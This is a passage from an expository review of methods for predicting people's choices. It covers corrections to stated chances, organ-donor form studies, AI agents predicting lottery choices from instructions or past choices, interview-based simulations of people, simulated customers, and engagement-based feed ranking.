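The inner average covers people in health *x* who gave a particular set of answers, and the outer average covers the answers of the whole population. The method requires real cases of both good and poor health for each set of answers, so unlike the snack method, it can't predict choices in a setting that nobody has experienced.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that follows the same people over time. In 2016, some participants aged 50 to 65 estimated their chances of working two years later under different states of health. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and employment.

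| Method | Increase in chance of being out of work due to poor health (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated chances at face value | 24.2 |
| Comparing people by their actual health | 15.8 |
| Comparing people by actual health, given the same stated chances | 13.8 |

People in poor health in 2018 were about twice as likely as others to have already been out of work in 2016, so some correction to the 15.8 seems justified. Méango and colleagues conclude that exaggerated answers caused a larger error here than differences between the healthy and the ill. That conclusion depends on the answers capturing all the relevant differences between people, and no experiment provides a true value to check it against. The combined estimate also has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 22 points, which easily includes the simple comparison.

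The study's design let the researchers examine what they would have lost if the stated chances and the real outcomes had come from different people. As in the A-or-B example, separate totals would have given them a range instead of a single number. If they had linked the two sets of data only by sex, the effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 points, allowing for sampling error. The range narrows to between 11 and 21 points if health in 2016 affected later employment only through health in 2018, but Méango and colleagues warn that this assumption may be false.

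Bernheim and colleagues could obtain a single number from separate groups because the same snacks appeared in both sets of data, so each snack had both a real and a hypothetical purchase rate. When each observation is a person instead of a snack, the real and hypothetical choices must come from the same person.

### Organ-donor forms and nudges

The snack method has had few independent tests. Naecker (2015), in *The Lives of Others*, applied the same approach to the forms on which Americans register as organ donors when they renew their driving licences. The forms differ between states in so many details of wording and layout that a direct comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one, but respondents can react to a whole form at once. Naecker estimated that asking people to answer yes or no lowers registration by two to three percentage points compared with letting them opt in.

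Kessler and Roth (2014), in *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, found that actual registrations fell when California switched from an opt-in question to one that required an answer. This matches the direction of Naecker's estimate but does not confirm its size. The match is encouraging because many policymakers had expected the change to increase registration.

Evidence on uncorrected answers is more mixed. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice, with four styles of hypothetical scenario for each. The scenarios gave some indication of the direction in which behaviour would change, but were unreliable about the size of the change. Learning a correction from such data would be difficult because there are only five nudges, compared with 189 snacks,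 and the relation between what people say and what they do may differ for nudges in different areas of life.

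## Predicting one person from instructions, interviews or past choices

The snack method predicts how many people will buy something. An *AI agent*, a language model that takes actions for a user, has to predict what one particular person would choose, and it cannot learn this by training on many people's pooled ratings. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out. The traveller could write better instructions or let the agent see their past flight choices.

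### Thirteen choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested both methods on choices between lotteries. Each of 267 Americans first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a larger but uncertain one. They could look back at these choices while writing instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agent. Their bonus depended on one decision, which could be an agent's or their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

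The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Ellis and Huang gave it different information about each person and counted how many of the 13 new choices it predicted correctly.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Two past choices from easy pairs | 68 |
| The person's written instructions | 71 |
| A description that the AI wrote from the 13 past choices | 73 |
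| The 13 past choices | 74 |
| The 13 past choices, using a standard risk model instead of an AI | 75 |

Even without any information, the agent predicted more accurately than random guessing, which would be right half the time, partly because one lottery was plainly better in some pairs. Out of 13 predictions per person, the instructions added about 0.8 correct ones and the past choices about 1.2. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a prediction per person.

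The risk model is a simple formula that assumes people value a lottery by its average utility and choose with some randomness. It estimates how much each person dislikes risk. On this task, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the language-model agent given the same 13 choices, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time.

Two past choices from the harder pairs were enough to predict a person's choices as well as the written instructions did. Two choices from easy pairs were less useful because nearly everyone chooses the same lottery in those pairs, so the choices do little to distinguish one person from another.

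### Why the instructions did worse

Predictions from the AI-written descriptions were significantly better than those from people's own instructions and about as good as those from the choices themselves, so words can convey most of what the choices reveal. The AI's descriptions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's instructions. People more often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while the AI more often wrote about "expected value". Someone who writes only that they like a high chance of winning hasn't told the agent how much money they would give up for it.

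Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. Lack of effort could also explain the short instructions, although people had to stay on the screen for at least a minute. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own, but it reached 74% when it used Claude's descriptions.

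Instructions did worst for people whose choices departed from the standard theory of risk. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, which under the theory should not change the choice. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each person's first 13 choices. Among people with none, instructions and past choices predicted about equally accurately. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for past choices.

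Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still affect their choices. The design may also have made past choices more useful for prediction here. Six of the 13 original pairs and six of the new ones tested for these reversals, so the agent could see how each person had responded to the same kind of problem.

### Whether people know which method suits them

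Past choices gave more accurate predictions for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. Thirteen choices are too few to be sure from these results that different methods suit different people.

The agent's two sets of predictions differed for about a quarter of the new choices, or three per person. Each choice had only two options, so one of the differing predictions had to be right. The average accuracies imply that the prediction based on past choices was right in about 57% of these cases. If that percentage were the same for everyone and each disagreement were independent, past choices would predict better by chance for about 48% of people and instructions for 30%, with 22% tied. These figures are close to what Ellis and Huang found, so the evidence from reversals is a better reason to think that the methods' relative accuracy depends on the person.

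Ellis and Huang also asked people which information an agent should use to choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that turned out to be more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. If the differences in accuracy were mostly luck, even people who knew themselves well could not have done much better. But people's beliefs about the methods were also wrong on average. Those who picked instructions expected them to predict better than past choices, when they actually predicted worse, and those who picked past choices greatly overestimated how much better past choices would predict. Always picking past choices would have been right for 62% of people.

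When agents had both kinds of information and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

These results come from one kind of decision, and the new choices were much like the old ones. Two of the new pairs were old pairs with ten times as much money at stake, and several others were slight variations. This similarity favours past choices, since instructions are most useful in situations the agent has not seen. For example, one sentence could tell the agent what a traveller thinks of layovers, which no number of lottery choices would reveal. Ellis and Huang also never repeated a question exactly, so we don't know how close 74% is to the best any method could achieve.

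### Simulating people from interviews

Interviews can cover much more of a person's life than a few sentences or 13 choices. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants then answered surveys and played economic games for money, and did both again two weeks later. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

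In the original version, which used GPT-4o, the simulations matched the person's answers to 69% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. People repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second for each person gave the study's main result, an average accuracy of 85% relative to people's own consistency.

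Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows results for 132 questions for which they also reported how well predicting the same answer for everyone would do.

| Prediction | Same answer as the person (%) | Divided by people's own consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 57.2 | 73 |
| Simulation from demographics | 58.6 | 74 |
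| Simulation from answers to other survey questions | 68.0 | 86 |
| Simulation from the interview | 68.2 | 87 |
| Simulation from both | 71.8 | 91 |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 78.8 | 100 |

The interview scores 85%, but giving everyone the same answer already scores 73%. From that baseline, the interview closes about half of the gap to people's own consistency, and the interview and survey together close about two thirds. That is still a large improvement over demographics, which add almost nothing.

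A simulation could also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone gives answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions match 68% of the time, but an observer who always predicts A is right 80% of the time. A simulation's score could therefore exceed 100% when its accuracy is divided by the person's own consistency.

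Some of the success comes from facts rather than preferences. The survey includes questions about topics such as marital status and work, and someone who tells the interviewer they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues removed questions that nearly duplicated the interview's. They estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

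### Harder tests of simulated people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulations on questions less similar to the information used to build them. They started from a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. An earlier test on this dataset had reported a relative accuracy of 88%, but did not check how accurately demographics alone would predict the answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared their answers with the simulations'.

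Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a prediction one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the simulations distinguish people who answered the same question differently.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
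| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not make the simulations significantly more accurate than demographics alone, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation from demographics might predict 3 for both, while a fuller one might predict 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point for each person, but only the fuller one ranks the two correctly. Correct rankings would help a company find its most interested customers, although with a correlation of 0.20 it would still make many mistakes.

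The simulations also did not reliably predict how framing affects choices. They showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment, which may have been described in the language model's training data, but did not reproduce one in a new experiment. An observer who wants to know how someone would choose under another default could easily mistake published findings in the model's output for information about that person.

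Low correlations would be unavoidable if most differences between people's answers were random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using 49 questions from the original dataset that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Comparing the two answers separates lasting differences from random variation. Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was from the question's average and found that 61% of the variation in these distances was stable. The simulations explained only about 5% of the variation.

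Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Someone might like jazz more than most people but coriander less, and this tells us little about whether they generally give high ratings. The simulations recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, so much of what the simulations missed was predictable.

Across four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the simulations, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Training on people's answers did not fix this. In one dataset, it made the simulations' answers vary almost as much as real people's, but the answers matched the people being simulated less closely than before. Comparing only the spread of answers would have made the training look successful.

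The records contained more information about people than the simulations used. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same records, training it on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 15% of the variation in one dataset, compared with 5% for the language model. The regression had an advantage, because the language model did not see anyone's answers to that question.

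Park and colleagues' results are better partly because they predicted survey answers on politics and society from interviews and surveys that covered the same topics. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations, which captured some of the stable differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but almost none on 29 other questions.

The newer model accounts for little of the difference. In Park and colleagues' study, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about four points, whether the simulations used only demographics or a full interview and survey. The additional information about each person therefore helped the newer model about as much as it helped the older one.

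Interviews can also help a model guess someone's personality without helping it predict their choices. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each and then asked them 25 questions about moral and practical dilemmas. A language model given the full interview predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Guessing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. The interviews did raise the model's success rate at guessing personality types from 33% to 54%.

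To find out why, Su and colleagues had another language model search the transcripts for relevant evidence. In 85% of the errors it examined, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. An interview may show that someone values both honesty and loyalty, but not which they would put first when a friend asks them to lie. The study is small, though its results make an average improvement of more than about three points unlikely. It also did not repeat the dilemmas, so some answers may have been impossible to predict from any interview.

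### From survey answers to behaviour

These tests mostly compare a simulation's answers with a person's stated answers. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study are a stricter test because participants could gain or lose real money. In one, the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the simulations' average error.

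| Prediction | Average error in the games |
|---|---|
| Average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 0.29 |
| The person's own choice two weeks apart | 0.21 |

The interview greatly improved predictions of survey answers but did not help here. People chose consistently enough that better predictions should have been possible, but the simulations stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of actual behaviour. Three of them co-founded a company that sells such simulations, so this negative result is more convincing because it goes against their financial interest.

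*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones who had to decide whether to pay. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a language model the customer's demographic profile and the conversation so far, then asked it to write the customer's next message. A language model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

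Among customers who never paid, 25% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was considering the offer in 22% of real messages and 40% of simulated ones. The simulations of eventual buyers were much closer to reality. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real customers 45%, so a company that tested sales tactics on these simulations would probably overestimate how well pressure works.

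Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can tell from half a conversation exactly who will lose interest. Even a simulation that was right on average would overstate the interest of future non-buyers and understate that of future buyers. Chen's simulations understated neither group's interest, so they overstated interest overall. When Chen told the model that it could be bored or impatient, the average error fell by four fifths, but the simulations now understated the interest of eventual buyers, as we would expect if they were nearly right on average but couldn't tell people apart. Interviews might have helped them do so, but these simulations used only demographics.

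*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 online shopping sessions from 3,526 people. A language model trained on shoppers' clicks was better at predicting their next action, and whether a session would end in a purchase, than a model that was only instructed to behave like a shopper.

### When clicks and stated wishes disagree

Ellis and Huang judged each method by how well it predicted later choices. That could be the wrong standard for an agent that is supposed to give people what they want. If someone had asked the agent to stop them taking foolish risks and then kept taking them, the agent would have scored badly for following that request.

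Social media companies have far more than 13 choices from each user. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, share the post or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether this ranking gave people the posts they said they wanted. For each of 806 US users, they collected the ten posts Twitter ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

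Overall, users rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts. For political posts, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet in the company's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. The ranking also selected posts that expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and reading them made users feel worse about those opponents.

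As with the pension records, more data of the same kind would not have corrected this. A longer record of clicks would help Twitter predict more precisely which posts hold someone's attention, but not whether that person wants to see them. A single survey answer about a political post can provide some of that missing information.

Milli and colleagues then ranked posts for each user by the user's stated wishes and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and political hostility, and more happiness, than Twitter's. But this was mostly because users had rejected posts from the other political side and posts that attacked their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore expose them to fewer opposing views, which some might regret on reflection.

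The new feed had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a full-scale version might look different. Users might have welcomed civil posts from political opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged posts one at a time in a survey instead of scrolling past them. Someone who says they don't want angry posts may be describing how they would like to be, or giving the answer that sounds best. A company that ranks posts by stated wishes therefore makes a normative assumption, as does one that ranks them by clicks.
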